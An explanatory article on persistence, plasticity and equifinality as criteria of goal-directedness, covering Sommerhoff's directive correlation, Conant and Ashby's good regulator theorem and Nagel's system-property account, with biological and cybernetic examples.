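# Persistence, plasticity and equifinality as criteria of goal-directedness

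## What persistence, plasticity and equifinality mean

Goal-directedness is the property of tending towards a state, or set of states, despite disturbance. On most accounts, a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched has this property, and many writers would say a thermostat does too. Biologists, philosophers and engineers have proposed persistence, plasticity and equifinality as three signs by which an observer can recognise it. All three concern how a thing behaves when disturbed, so an observer can look for them without first deciding whether the thing has a mind. Philosophers still disagree about whether these signs are sufficient for goal-directedness, partly because some very simple objects seem to show them.

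### A thirsty dog and its water bowl

Somebody carries a thirsty dog from the kitchen, where its water bowl is, to an upstairs bedroom. A minute later the dog is back in the kitchen, drinking.

A system is the part of the world an observer chooses to study, which here is the dog in the house. Its state is a description of it at one moment, in terms the observer chooses. If only the dog's location matters, the state is a point on the floor plan, and the state space (the set of all states the system could be in) is the whole plan. An observer who also cared whether the doors were open would need a larger state space, with a copy of the floor plan for every combination of open and shut doors.

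The target set is the state or states towards which the system tends. For the dog, this is the patch of floor from which it can reach the water. Other authors call this a goal state, a focal condition or a target configuration. A perturbation is a change imposed on the system or its surroundings that would take the system away from the target set if left uncorrected, such as carrying the dog upstairs or shutting the kitchen door.

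An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from surrounding states and then does not leave unless something perturbs it. The patch around the bowl is an attractor only while the dog is thirsty. Once the dog has drunk, it wanders off, so a description of the whole afternoon would need thirst as a further variable. The basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system ends up at the attractor. The bedroom lies in the basin, but a locked cellar does not, because a dog shut in there cannot reach the bowl.

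The dog comes back partly because of negative feedback, in which a system responds to the remaining gap between itself and its target by acting to close it. The dog overshoots the kitchen, smells the water behind it and turns round. The textbook example is the thermostat, which Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn use in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*. When a draught or an open window pushes the room away from the set temperature, the thermostat acts to reduce the difference.

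### Three criteria, and how two of them come apart

Equifinality means that different initial states lead to the same final state. It concerns only the starting points. The dog ends up at the bowl whether it starts in the bedroom, the hall or the garden.

Plasticity brings in the route. A system is plastic if it can reach the same target set by different paths or from different starting points. The dog usually comes through the hall; if someone shuts the hall door, it goes round by the dining room. (Neural plasticity, the capacity of a brain to rewire itself, is a different matter.)

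Persistence means that a system continues towards the target set, within limits, despite perturbations along the way. Something in the system changes to compensate for them. For example, when someone drags a dog back by the collar, the dog pulls harder.

Authors define plasticity and persistence differently. In Ernest Nagel's account, as Okasha (2022) reports it in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, plasticity covers both alternative pathways and multiple starting points. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, defines plasticity by starting points alone and counts a change of route as persistence. A rat looking for food at the centre of a maze is plastic because it gets there from any entrance, and persistent because it finds another way when an experimenter blocks a passage. The detour through the dining room is therefore plasticity on Nagel's usage and persistence on Kodaj's.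 The two concepts overlap because pushing a system off its course halfway in effect gives it a new starting point. Persistence adds compensation, a change in what the system does that makes up for the disturbance.

Four cases show that a system can have either property without the other.

| | Persistent | Not persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Plastic** | A rat in a maze | A frog striking at a fly |
| **Not plastic** | Sparrows rebuilding a nest | A machine aimed at a lamp it cannot sense |

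A rat can both go round obstacles and change its whole manner of moving. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) relays the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that a rat that has learned a maze on foot will swim to the food box if someone floods the maze.

The frog example comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which points out that the strike is probably too fast for a signal from the eye to reach the muscles in time to alter it. A frog can strike to the left or the right, from the bank or from a leaf, so its movement varies with the situation. But nothing corrects the strike once it has begun, so a fly that shifts in time survives. The machine in the last cell comes from the same paper. Its builder has set it to run into a luminous object although it is insensitive to light, so it reaches the object only if the lamp and the machine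 stay where the builder assumed they would be.

In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, the Scottish biologist E. S. Russell (1945) describes sparrows that nested in his roof gutter. They lost their nest several times, and each time they built another in the same place by the same means. Russell offers them as an example of persistence that may be quite stereotyped.

No two nests contain the same straws, so whether birds build them by different means or by roughly the same means depends on how finely the building is described. In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield turned this worry into a general objection. If the start or the middle of a process is described finely enough, and the end coarsely enough, a single path becomes many paths to one result, and any behaviour counts as plastic. Kodaj answers that the start, path and end must all be described at the same level of detail. This rules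 out the uneven description, but the observer still chooses the level, so anyone who claims that something is plastic should say which differences between paths count.

### Where the criteria came from

Biologists came to take equifinality seriously because of experiments on sea urchins. In the 1880s the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle and watched the other grow. It became what Hans Driesch, in his Gifford Lectures, called a typical half-embryo, as if a razor had cut a whole one in two. This suggested that each cell could make only its own part of the embryo. Driesch tried something similar on sea urchins, which *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* dates to 1891, but he separated the two cells, whereas Roux had left the dead one attached. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, thirty of fifty separated cells survived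 the first divisions. Driesch expected partial embryos, but the next morning he found complete larvae, smaller than normal.

Driesch came to believe that no physical mechanism could account for this, and he put a non-physical factor, entelechy, in its place. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy found a less drastic reading in the middle of the twentieth century. He treated equifinality as a feature of open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, as every living body does. A small example shows the mechanism. A drip feeds a drug into a patient's blood at a constant rate *a*, and the kidneys clear a fixed fraction *k* of whatever is there each hour. The amount *x* then changes at the rate $dx/dt = a - kx$, with the solution

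$$x(t) = \frac{a}{k} + \left(x_0 - \frac{a}{k}\right)e^{-kt}.$$

The starting amount $x_0$ appears only in the term that decays to zero, so the level settles at $a/k$ whether the patient began with none of the drug or with a large dose. By contrast, in a sealed flask with no reaction, the final amount equals the starting amount.

Equifinality alone is weak evidence of a goal, since few people would say that the drug level has one. Russell recognized this problem, writing that a stone rolls until it reaches the bottom of the hill and that an unstable physical system may reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. He thought that active persistence and the use of alternative means were distinctive of living things.

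The American psychologist William James gave the best-known statement of the idea of alternative means in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog under water beneath an inverted jar. The bubbles stay trapped there, while the frog explores until it finds the rim. Romeo can vary his path indefinitely to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

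James took this to be the mark of a mind. But he also cites experiments by the physiologist Friedrich Goltz that complicate this conclusion, in which frogs without cerebral hemispheres often found their way out from under the glass too. This could mean, as Goltz concluded, that a frog's intelligence lies elsewhere in its brain, or that reaching a fixed end by varying means takes less mind than James supposed. Later writers mostly took the second view, keeping his test but dropping his inference that passing it shows a mind.

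Russell was among them. He listed five marks of what he called directive activity, and refused to read any of them as a sign of conscious purpose:

1. Action stops when the animal or tissue reaches the goal.
2. If it does not reach the goal, action usually continues.
3. The action may vary, with one method replacing another or making up for its weakness.
4. The same goal may follow from different beginnings and by different ways.
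5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

For the first mark, he cited a beetle on its back, which stops struggling as soon as someone hands it an object to cling to. Its effort ends when the result is achieved, even if someone else supplies it. For the third, he used *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. Under a stream of irritating particles, it bends away. If that fails, it briefly reverses the beating of its hairs to throw the particles off. Then it contracts into the tube repeatedly, and finally it breaks loose and swims away to build another. The order of these responses can vary. For the fourth, he cited newts that lose the lens of an eye and regrow it from the edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo.

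In a 1947 lecture, R. B. Braithwaite introduced plasticity into the philosophical analysis of goals. He meant by it the variety of causal chains that would lead to the same end under different circumstances, including circumstances that might have held but did not. A single successful run is weak evidence of plasticity, since a fixed sequence of movements could have produced it.

Russell held that no inorganic system shares the directiveness of living things. Two years before his book came out, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had argued otherwise. Their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, a project that failed, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and they defined a goal as a final condition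 in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A torpedo that steers towards its target has such a final condition to reach, whereas a clock does not, even though it runs in an orderly way. They attributed this difference to the torpedo's negative feedback, in which the margin of error at each moment controls the next movement.

They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require such feedback, yet they count the frog's strike as purposeful even though it isn't corrected on the way. They reconcile the two by requiring only that some signal from the goal arrive at some time, and the frog does see the fly before it strikes. This condition is looser than correction on the way, and only correction on the way amounts to persistence. Feedback also doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. A machine that steers by a light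 and overshoots receives a stronger signal to turn back; if it then overshoots further, its swings grow until it misses altogether. Okasha's example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up raises a different problem. We would ordinarily say that the fish is still swimming for the stream, but no signals can come from a goal that no longer exists.

### A property of the whole

The three criteria describe what an organised system does as a whole, and they do not require any of its parts to hold an intention. Nagel, whom Okasha quotes on this point, held that a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised.

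Another of Driesch's experiments illustrates the role of organisation. He squeezed dividing sea-urchin embryos between plates, so that nuclei ended up in regions where they would not normally be. If each nucleus carried instructions for one particular part, the larvae should have been jumbled. They were normal, according to Oxford University Press' *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification*, and Driesch concluded that what a cell becomes depends in a general way on its position within the whole. Wound healing is a similar case. One kind of tissue contracts the wound while another spreads over it. The surgeon Alexis Carrel, on whom Russell relies here, reported that if one of the two is prevented from working, the other speeds up and the wound closes on the same schedule. Carrel made this claim in a popular book, and Russell gives no measurements. If Carrel is right, the two tissues together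 keep the closure on schedule.

Okasha doubts that persistent and plastic behaviour is enough for goal-directedness. He argues that the same behaviour is compatible with many different goals. He also points out that people, who surely have goals, are often neither persistent nor plastic, because they give up or change their minds. Saying that a person who gives up had the goal only until then would save the criteria but make them harder to test. Okasha would prefer to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. If there is no such state, he suspects that embryos, thermostats and foraging animals are grouped together only because they seem similar to human observers.

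In his own example, the *Portia* spider makes long detours to reach its prey, even losing sight of it, and appears to plan them, but experiments indicate that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Inferring a plan from the detours would therefore be a mistake. The criteria claim only that the spider reaches its prey by varying routes, which is true.

Animal psychologists use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense, close to the one Okasha prefers. For Anthony Dickinson, a rat's lever-pressing is goal-directed only if it depends on whether the rat still wants the reward and on whether pressing still produces it. A rat that keeps pressing for food it has learned to dislike is acting from habit. The discussion below concerns the broad sense, which covers the thermostat and the embryo.

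### Goals and functions

A behaviour's goal is different from its function, though the two are easy to confuse. On the usual evolutionary account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A stag's antlers have a function but cannot have a goal, because they do nothing that could be on or off course.

When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two usually coincide. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that they can differ, and gave the example, quoted by Okasha, of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Wright said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter can establish this with lamps, because artificial light separates brightness from everything that normally goes with it. If the plankton follow the lamp, their movement regulates light. But according to Wright, the function of the movement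 is to provide a steady supply of oxygen, which in nature varies with sunlight.

Okasha agrees that light is the main cue, but thinks the advantage that selection favoured is more likely to be something like escape from predators. The distinction still holds, because dim light and safety from predators merely tend to occur together. He is less persuaded by Wright's further suggestion that a function may be a consequence of the goal. If a behaviour leads to a goal, and reaching the goal leads to some benefit, then reaching the goal is itself beneficial, and a biologist could name the goal as the function.

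Goals and functions also differ in that goals belong to whole systems and functions to their parts. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby treats a thermostat as arguably a goal-directed system and says the function of its bimetallic strip, the piece of metal that bends as the room warms, is to gauge temperature. He defends the view that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. On that view, we have to establish what the whole system tends towards before we can say what the strip is for.

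## Aiming at a moving target and Sommerhoff's directive correlation

A pheasant flies across in front of a hunter, 30 metres away, at 15 metres a second. Shot travelling at 300 metres a second takes a tenth of a second to reach that distance, and in that time the bird moves 1.5 metres. To hit it, the hunter has to aim 1.5 metres ahead, or one metre ahead if the bird flies at 10 metres a second. A good hunter changes his aim to suit the bird, and he has to do it before he can know whether he will hit.

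In *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) based his account of goal-directedness on this kind of match between an action and its circumstances, which he called directive correlation. According to Nagel, whom Okasha quotes, Sommerhoff wanted the account to cover people, living systems incapable of intentions and inanimate objects.

### The parts of the definition

The definition involves three moments. At the earliest, $t_0$, there is a coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common"), a state of affairs that affects both the response and the circumstance at $t_1$. For the hunter, it is the bird's position, speed and direction when he first sees it. At $t_1$, when he fires, the response is where the gun points, and the circumstance is where the bird is and how it is moving. The focal condition, Sommerhoff's name for the target set, is at $t_2$, and here it is the shot meeting the bird.

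The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, with respect to that focal condition, if two things hold over some range of values of the coenetic variable:

1. Any change in the coenetic variable within the range would change both the response and the circumstance.
2. Each pair of response and circumstance that results would bring about the focal condition, and mismatched pairs would not.

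Both conditions concern what would have happened if the bird had flown differently, so a film of one successful shot cannot establish either. The definition also removes the worry that a goal seems to involve a future event guiding a present one. The aim at $t_1$ and the bird's position fit each other because both depend on what happened at $t_0$, and the hit at $t_2$ has no influence on the aim.

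The hunter comes from the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, who adopted Sommerhoff's scheme as perhaps the most general account of regulation. Their coenetic variable has several components: the angle at which the bird comes, the hunter's posture at that moment, the wind and the light. They write $D$ for the set of all these possible disturbances. For each disturbance $d$, let $\varphi(d)$ be what happens to the bird and the gun, and $\rho(d)$ what happens in the hunter's brain. A third mapping, $\psi$, gives the outcome of the two together. If $G$ is the set of outcomes in which the shot hits the bird, the hunter is a good regulator if and only if

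$$\psi(\rho(d), \varphi(d)) \in G \quad \text{for every } d \text{ in } D.$$

These sets don't have to consist of numbers, so the same formula can describe an airport, where $D$ contains snow, changes in demand and mechanical emergencies, and the control tower takes the hunter's place. In 1970 Conant and Ashby thought the formulation had survived twenty years of scrutiny and covered the great majority of accepted cases of regulation.

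The formula is slightly looser than Sommerhoff's definition of directive correlation, though, because it covers any reliable success, not only success that comes from matching. If the hunter had a gun whose shot filled the whole sky, he could fire straight up every time and satisfy the formula. He would not satisfy Sommerhoff's first condition, because his response would never change.

### Five places and five aims

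Suppose the bird can be in any of five places when the shot arrives, and the gun can point at any of the same five. Of the 25 pairs of place and aim, five are hits. A directively correlated aim hits every time. If the bird is equally likely to be in each place, an aim independent of the bird's position hits one time in five, whether the hunter picks it at random or always fires at the middle.

The assumption of equal likelihood matters because if the bird spends half its time in one place, a gun clamped to point there will hit half the time without responding to anything. A good hit rate is therefore weak evidence of directive correlation unless the observer knows how much the target moved about.

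| How the gun points | Hits, with the bird equally often in each place | Directively correlated, with respect to hitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Always at place 3 | 1 in 5 | No: the aim never changes |
| At random | 1 in 5 | No: the aim does not depend on the bird |
| Follows the bird, but swings only from place 2 to place 4 | 3 in 5 | Yes, over three places |
| Follows the bird everywhere | 5 in 5 | Yes, over all five |
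| Follows the bird, but always one place to its left | 0 in 5 | No: the pairs vary together but never hit |

The fourth row is special because exactly one possible rule for aiming hits in all five places. A rule assigns one of five aims to each place, so there are $5^5 = 3125$ possible rules.

The third and fourth rows differ in what Sommerhoff calls the degree of directive correlation. He measures it by the range of the coenetic variable over which the match holds, so the gun with the wider swing has the higher degree. But one hunter may be able to hit fast birds only in still air, and another may be able to hit slow birds in any wind. Neither range includes the other, so it is not obvious which hunter has the higher degree.

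A wide range is also different from reliability. A hunter might choose the right aim for every place, but have hands that shake so much that he hits only three times in five, as often as the gun in the third row. His response doesn't guarantee a hit for any place, so on a strict reading of the definition he is not directively correlated with the bird at all. That seems too strict, since every real marksman misses sometimes.

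Conant and Ashby mention two measures that allow for partial success. One is the typical size of the error, as a root mean square. The other is entropy, which measures how varied the outcomes are and works even for outcomes that can't be put on a scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. If the only outcomes are hit and miss, the random aim in the table has an entropy of about 0.72 bits and the perfect aim has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby choose entropy and define successful regulation as minimizing it. But this definition leaves out the goal. The gun that always fires one place to the left would count as a perfect success, because its outcome is always the same and its entropy is therefore also zero.

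Their theorem, which gives the paper its title, depends on this choice. Suppose the hunter sometimes uses two different aims in the same situation, and they lead to different outcomes. He could make his outcomes less varied overall by favouring the aim whose outcome is already more common, so he was not yet doing his best. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each state of the system it regulates, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system. In the five-place example, the model is a list of five aims. It is a model of the bird's position, not of the hit, so a regulator can have a model in this sense without representing its goal.

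### Why the aim and the target have to be independent

The five hits are interesting only because the other twenty pairs are possible. A gun that slides freely on ice is a case where only matching pairs are possible. A bigger powder charge gives the shot more momentum forwards and the gun more momentum backwards. The charge can be treated as the coenetic variable, the gun's recoil as the response, the shot's momentum as the circumstance, and the cancelling of the two momenta a moment later as the focal condition. If we ignore friction and the gas from the barrel, every change in the charge changes both momenta, and they still cancel. Yet nobody would say that the gun slides back in order to keep the total at zero, because conservation of momentum makes any other total impossible.

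Sommerhoff excludes such cases by requiring the response and the circumstance to be independent apart from their shared cause. General laws must allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other. This is the orthogonality requirement, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure and which Nagel later borrowed to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The hunter meets it because no law of physics stops him from pointing the gun at a tree while the bird is overhead. His aim follows the bird because of a particular arrangement of eyes, nerves and muscles, and a blindfold would break that connection.

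It is hard to separate what belongs to the laws from what belongs to the arrangement. Suppose somebody bolts the barrel to one end of a long rod and fixes the other end to the target. The gun now points at the target wherever the target moves. The two are held together by bolts that somebody could undo, not by laws, so the rod seems to pass the orthogonality test as well as the hunter does. One could accept this and call the rod a very crude tracking device, but then orthogonality excludes less than it first appeared to.

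According to Suppes (2012), *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Nagel adopted the requirement that known laws of nature do not tie the variables together. He accepted that whether a system counts as goal-directed then depends on the state of science, and thought it honest to admit this. Oddly, a system could stop counting as goal-directed because physicists discovered a law, although nothing about the system had changed.

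Independence also probably doesn't exclude every system that merely settles down. A pendulum can start with any combination of position and velocity, but Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a pendulum returning to rest as a plain example of something that is not goal-directed. Ashby seems to have thought that equilibrium and directive correlation were closely related. *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his journal on ashby.info, lists notes from 1961 on getting from one to the other.

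### Seconds, seasons and generations

Nothing in the definition fixes how long $t_0$ comes before $t_1$. Sommerhoff uses this freedom to bring behaviour, learning and evolution under one scheme.

The interval is about a second for the hunter's single shot, but the same scheme also describes how he learned to shoot over a few seasons. Here the coenetic variable is the usual speed of the birds where he practised. It affects both how far ahead he habitually aims and the speed of the birds he meets this year, because the local birds change little from year to year. If they had been slower, he would have learned a shorter lead, and the shorter lead would have been right. The match fails if he travels to a place with faster birds, until he has had time to learn again.

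Over generations, the response is an inherited trait. Snowshoe hares are brown in summer and white in winter, which hides them from predators. The shared cause is the long history of snowy winters where their ancestors lived. This history shaped the hares' inherited timetable for changing colour through natural selection. It is also connected with the snow that falls there now, because climates usually persist. If the ancestral winters had been snowless, selection would not have favoured white coats, and the present winters would probably be snowless too.

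The hare also shows how two of these time scales can work together. Within a single year, shortening days trigger the change of coat, whether or not the hare sees snow. The season is the coenetic variable, the coat is the response, the snow is the circumstance and staying hidden is the focal condition. The hare stays hidden as long as the snow arrives at the usual time. When snow comes late, the hare is white on brown ground, and nothing in the yearly mechanism corrects the error. Only selection, which works more slowly, could change when the coat turns white.

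Some biologists will resist this extension. On the view that Okasha describes, Darwinism rules out calling evolution goal-directed but allows the term for evolution's products, such as the behaviour of a hare. In Sommerhoff's scheme, a lineage's fit to its surroundings has the same form as a hunter's aim. This does not commit him to a plan in evolution, because the shared cause lies in the past. But anyone who holds that goal-directedness is just directive correlation will have trouble explaining why the hare's behaviour is goal-directed and the lineage's evolution is not.

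### Aiming without feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback, but Sommerhoff's definition does not require it. A hunter cannot alter the path of a shot after pulling the trigger, and a frog cannot correct its strike at a fly once the strike has begun. Both actions still count as goal-directed because the aim and the position of the prey vary together before the shot or strike.

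Conant and Ashby distinguish two ways a regulator can get information about a disturbance. Under cause control, it senses the disturbance directly. Under error control, which is ordinary feedback, it detects the disturbance only through its effect on what is being regulated. Both fit the general scheme, since the regulator receives information about the disturbance either way. But error control always leaves some variation in the outcome, because the regulator can correct an error only after it has occurred.

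Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow's blood temperature. A centre in the cow's brain increases the heat produced in the muscles and liver, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and drives a stream of ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature rises without falling first, because the skin detects the cold air and the nervous system acts before the blood is affected. Conant and Ashby conclude that feedback is a primitive and inferior method, which the cow keeps in reserve.

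Feedback is inferior to anticipation only if the regulator can sense every cause that matters. Feedback responds to any disturbance that produces an error, including ones that neither evolution nor an engineer allowed for. Anticipation is also imperfect, since the rise in the cow's temperature is itself a small error. Because feedback leaves some error, whether it meets Sommerhoff's definition depends on how narrowly the observer draws the focal condition. A feedback mechanism cannot hold the blood at exactly its normal temperature, so it would fail the second condition if that were the focal condition. It can hold the blood within half a degree of normal, so it would pass if the focal condition allowed that range.

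Directive correlation therefore covers plasticity more directly than persistence. To cover persistence, the observer has to let the coenetic variable include perturbations that arrive along the way. Suppose a current pushes a homing torpedo off course. The push is the coenetic variable, the torpedo's new heading is the circumstance, the angle of its rudder is the response and the collision with the ship is the focal condition. A later push starts another directive correlation with the same focal condition. A persistent system shows a series of these, whereas the hunter's shot shows only one, because he can't correct it after firing.

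### Luck, failure and the choice of outcome

A hunter who shuts his eyes, fires and hits a pheasant is not directively correlated with it, because his aim would have been the same if the bird had been somewhere else. An observer who saw only the hit could not tell whether the aim depended on the bird's position. Repeated hits on a moving target are much stronger evidence that it did. If the bird is equally likely to be in any of five places for each shot, an aim unrelated to its position has one chance in 3,125 of hitting five times in a row.

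A system can still satisfy Sommerhoff's definition if it came to exist by luck. If somebody wires a gun wrongly and accidentally produces one that tracks birds, it satisfies the definition as fully as a gun that an engineer designed for the purpose. This is typical of theories like Sommerhoff's. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) explains that these theories ground goal-directedness in how a system is currently organised, and that appealing to a designer's intentions would explain one teleological notion by another. He repeats an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a weapon turns out to be organised so as to kill innocent victims, contrary to what its designer intended.

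Sommerhoff's definition has more difficulty with failure than with luck. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat surely has a goal, but it never reaches it, and its crouching is as consistent with hunting a bird as with hunting a mouse. The obvious repair, as Tugby says, is to look at what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Sommerhoff's definition already concerns what would have happened, but it also requires the actual response and circumstance to bring about the focal condition. The cat at the empty hole doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a marksman who narrowly misses.

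One could drop that requirement and say that the cat is directed at mice if its movements would be directively correlated with a mouse's over some range of possible appearances. If it would have pounced on a wren just as readily, then its target set is small animals in general, which is reasonable for a cat. But then someone has to decide which unrealised situations count. Tugby argues that the most obvious counterfactual versions of this kind of theory either face counterexamples or become empty. They could become empty because, with enough freedom to choose the imagined circumstances, we can find some in which almost any object would reach almost any outcome.

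The observer also chooses the outcome, though the definition limits this choice a little. The focal condition has to follow only from the matched pairs of place and aim, so it cannot be a loud bang, which follows from all 25 pairs. But the bird's fall, its death and the loss of one member from the local flock each follow only from the matched pairs, and the definition does not make any one of them *the* goal. Ashby, who returned to directive correlation in his journal between 1958 and 1963, noted in 1961 that people often forget that planning must have a goal, and ashby.info indexes the note under directive correlation's "need for goal". Ashby's formula with Conant has the same gap, since somebody has to say which outcomes belong in $G$.

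Directive correlation is still partly objective. Once an observer has named the coenetic variable, the response, the circumstance and the focal condition, whether the correlation holds is a matter of fact that anyone can test by moving the target. But an ingenious observer can name four things that satisfy the definition where there is no goal. Suppose two oaks in the same valley both grow a wide ring in a wet summer and a narrow one in a dry summer. Centuries later, an archaeologist lines up the matching rings in beams cut from the two trees and dates them to the same years. The summers' rainfall is the coenetic variable, the rings of one oak are the response, the rings of the other are the circumstance and the correct dating is the focal condition. Different rainfall would have changed both sets of rings, and they would still have matched. Mismatched rings would not have led to the dating.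 And no general law prevents one oak from growing a wide ring while the other grows a narrow one, since disease or the fall of a neighbouring tree could cause this.

So the first oak's growth is directively correlated with the second's, with respect to an archaeologist's success. The rainfall ties the two oaks together in just the same way as the bird's flight ties the hunter's aim to the bird's position, so that link is no reason to exclude the oaks. The oak does not seem to grow its rings *because* this will lead to the dating, and Sommerhoff's conditions do not require this. The conditions may still be necessary for goal-directedness, but the oaks are good evidence that they are not sufficient.

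Nagel, who was sympathetic to Sommerhoff's approach, raised a more general doubt in 1961, which Suppes quotes at length. Before Newton, people regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed that each kind of thing moved to its natural place. Physicists later reclassified them. Nagel thought it at least an open question whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis, or whether the same system may often be classified either way, depending on the analyst's perspective.

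## Water in the blood and Nagel's account of persistence and plasticity

Despite these doubts, Nagel worked out a detailed account of what makes a system goal-directed. He gave it formally in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended it in "Teleology Revisited", his lectures at Columbia University in 1977. His example there was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. (The figure is roughly right for plasma, the liquid part of blood. Whole blood is nearer 80 per cent water.)

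Bedau describes a system with two main parts. The kidneys remove water from the blood, and the muscles release water into it. When a person drinks or sweats, both organs change their rates, and together they restore the water content, which stays near 90 per cent unless the system breaks down.

### A worked example

Suppose someone's blood contains 4,500 grams of water and 500 grams of everything else, making it exactly 90 per cent water. The target set is every water content between 89.5 and 90.5 per cent. The figures here are invented for simplicity.

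Let *a* be the water that the kidneys remove each hour, *b* the water that the muscles release, and *w* the net gain from drinking and sweating, all in grams. The water content stays constant when

$$a = b + w.$$

| What happens | *w* | *b* | *a* | Water content after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person rests | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90.0% |
| A drug doubles the kidneys' rate, and the muscles do not respond | 0 | 100 | 200 | 89.4% |
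| The same drug, and the muscles respond | 0 | 200 | 200 | 90.0% |
| The person drinks, and neither organ responds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.6% |
| The person drinks, and both organs respond | 100 | 60 | 160 | 90.0% |
| The person drinks, and only the kidneys respond | 100 | 100 | 200 | 90.0% |

The drug would take the blood out of the target set within three hours if the muscles did not respond. When they do, its water content stays at 90 per cent, although both organs now work at twice their old rate. So a persistent system only has to reach some combination of rates that balances, and its parts do not have to return to their earlier condition.

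The last two rows show plasticity. The body can deal with the same drink by changing both rates or by changing only one.

The table leaves out a small drift. The organs respond to the water content itself, so the content has to change slightly before they adjust their rates. Bedau notes that theories like Nagel's allow for this, because they require a system only to oscillate around its goal or approach it ever more closely.

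### The general definition

Nagel's definition, which Tugby sets out, begins with a system *S*, its environment *E* and a goal state *G*. The parts of *S* that affect whether it is in *G* are *A*, *B*, *C* and so on. Each has a state variable, which Nagel writes as $A_x$, $B_y$ or $C_z$. These variables need not be numbers. For example, a valve may be open or shut. Their values at one moment make up the state of the whole system, $(A_x B_y C_z \ldots)$, and only some combinations of values produce *G*.

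Suppose *S* is in *G* at $t_0$. A primary variation is a change in one variable that would take *S* out of *G* if the other variables kept their values. *S* is directively organised with respect to *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, other variables change so that at a later time $t_1$ *S* is still in *G* or heading back to it.

In the blood example, the kidneys are *A* and the muscles are *B*, and the drug causes a primary variation in *A*. Drinking at first changes only the organs' environment. Nagel therefore adds a variable for the environment, $F_w$, and applies the same condition to changes in it.

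A system can stay in *G* without being directively organised. A sealed bag of blood in a refrigerator keeps its water content for weeks. But if a nurse injects water into the bag, the blood stays diluted, because nothing in the bag compensates.

The definition does not specify how the compensation works, so it can apply to both a kidney and a thermostat. Tugby points out that this has another advantage, because an observer can find out a system's goal by disturbing it, before knowing what any of its parts are for. If the observer had to know the parts' functions first, identifying a part's function by its contribution to a goal, as Nagel did, would be circular.

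Directive organisation, like directive correlation, comes in degrees. Here the degree depends on the range of primary variations for which the system can compensate. Suppose that the kidneys can remove between 20 and 800 grams of water an hour, and the muscles can release between 0 and 250. Together they can then balance anything from a net loss of 230 grams an hour to a net gain of 800, as long as the muscles have water to release. If disease fixes the muscles' rate at 100, the range shrinks to between a loss of 80 and a gain of 700. The healthy system is more directively organised than the diseased one because its range extends further at both ends.

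If the definition is right, Nagel can translate statements about goals into statements about causes. "The kidneys removed more water in order to keep the blood at 90 per cent" becomes a statement that extra water made the kidneys remove more, in a system whose parts compensate in this way over a certain range. Nagel thought that the two statements differ in emphasis, with the first drawing attention to where the process ends and the second to what started it. Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, considered this translation the important result, because it means that explanations of goal-directed processes in biology have, in principle, the same structure as explanations in physics.

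### Intentions, programs and systems

Nagel called his account the system-property view, and in 1977 he compared it with two others. On the intentional view, the standard case of goal-directedness is a person who has an end in mind and acts to bring it about. This view easily explains how a goal can affect behaviour before anyone reaches it, because the intention comes before the action. But kidneys, plants and homing missiles have no intentions, so the intentional view excludes many of the cases Nagel wanted to explain.

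Woodfield, who held a version of the intentional view, answered that wanting something is the core of our concept of a goal, and that we extend the concept to any process that results from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied with the example of a tadpole turning into a frog. If anything in the tadpole represents the frog, it is perhaps some complex arrangement of genetic material, and Nagel saw no useful sense in which this resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks that Nagel is right about the tadpole, but that Woodfield may still be right that biologists' talk of goals is somewhat anthropomorphic. These two points are compatible, because people can extend a word because of a poor analogy.

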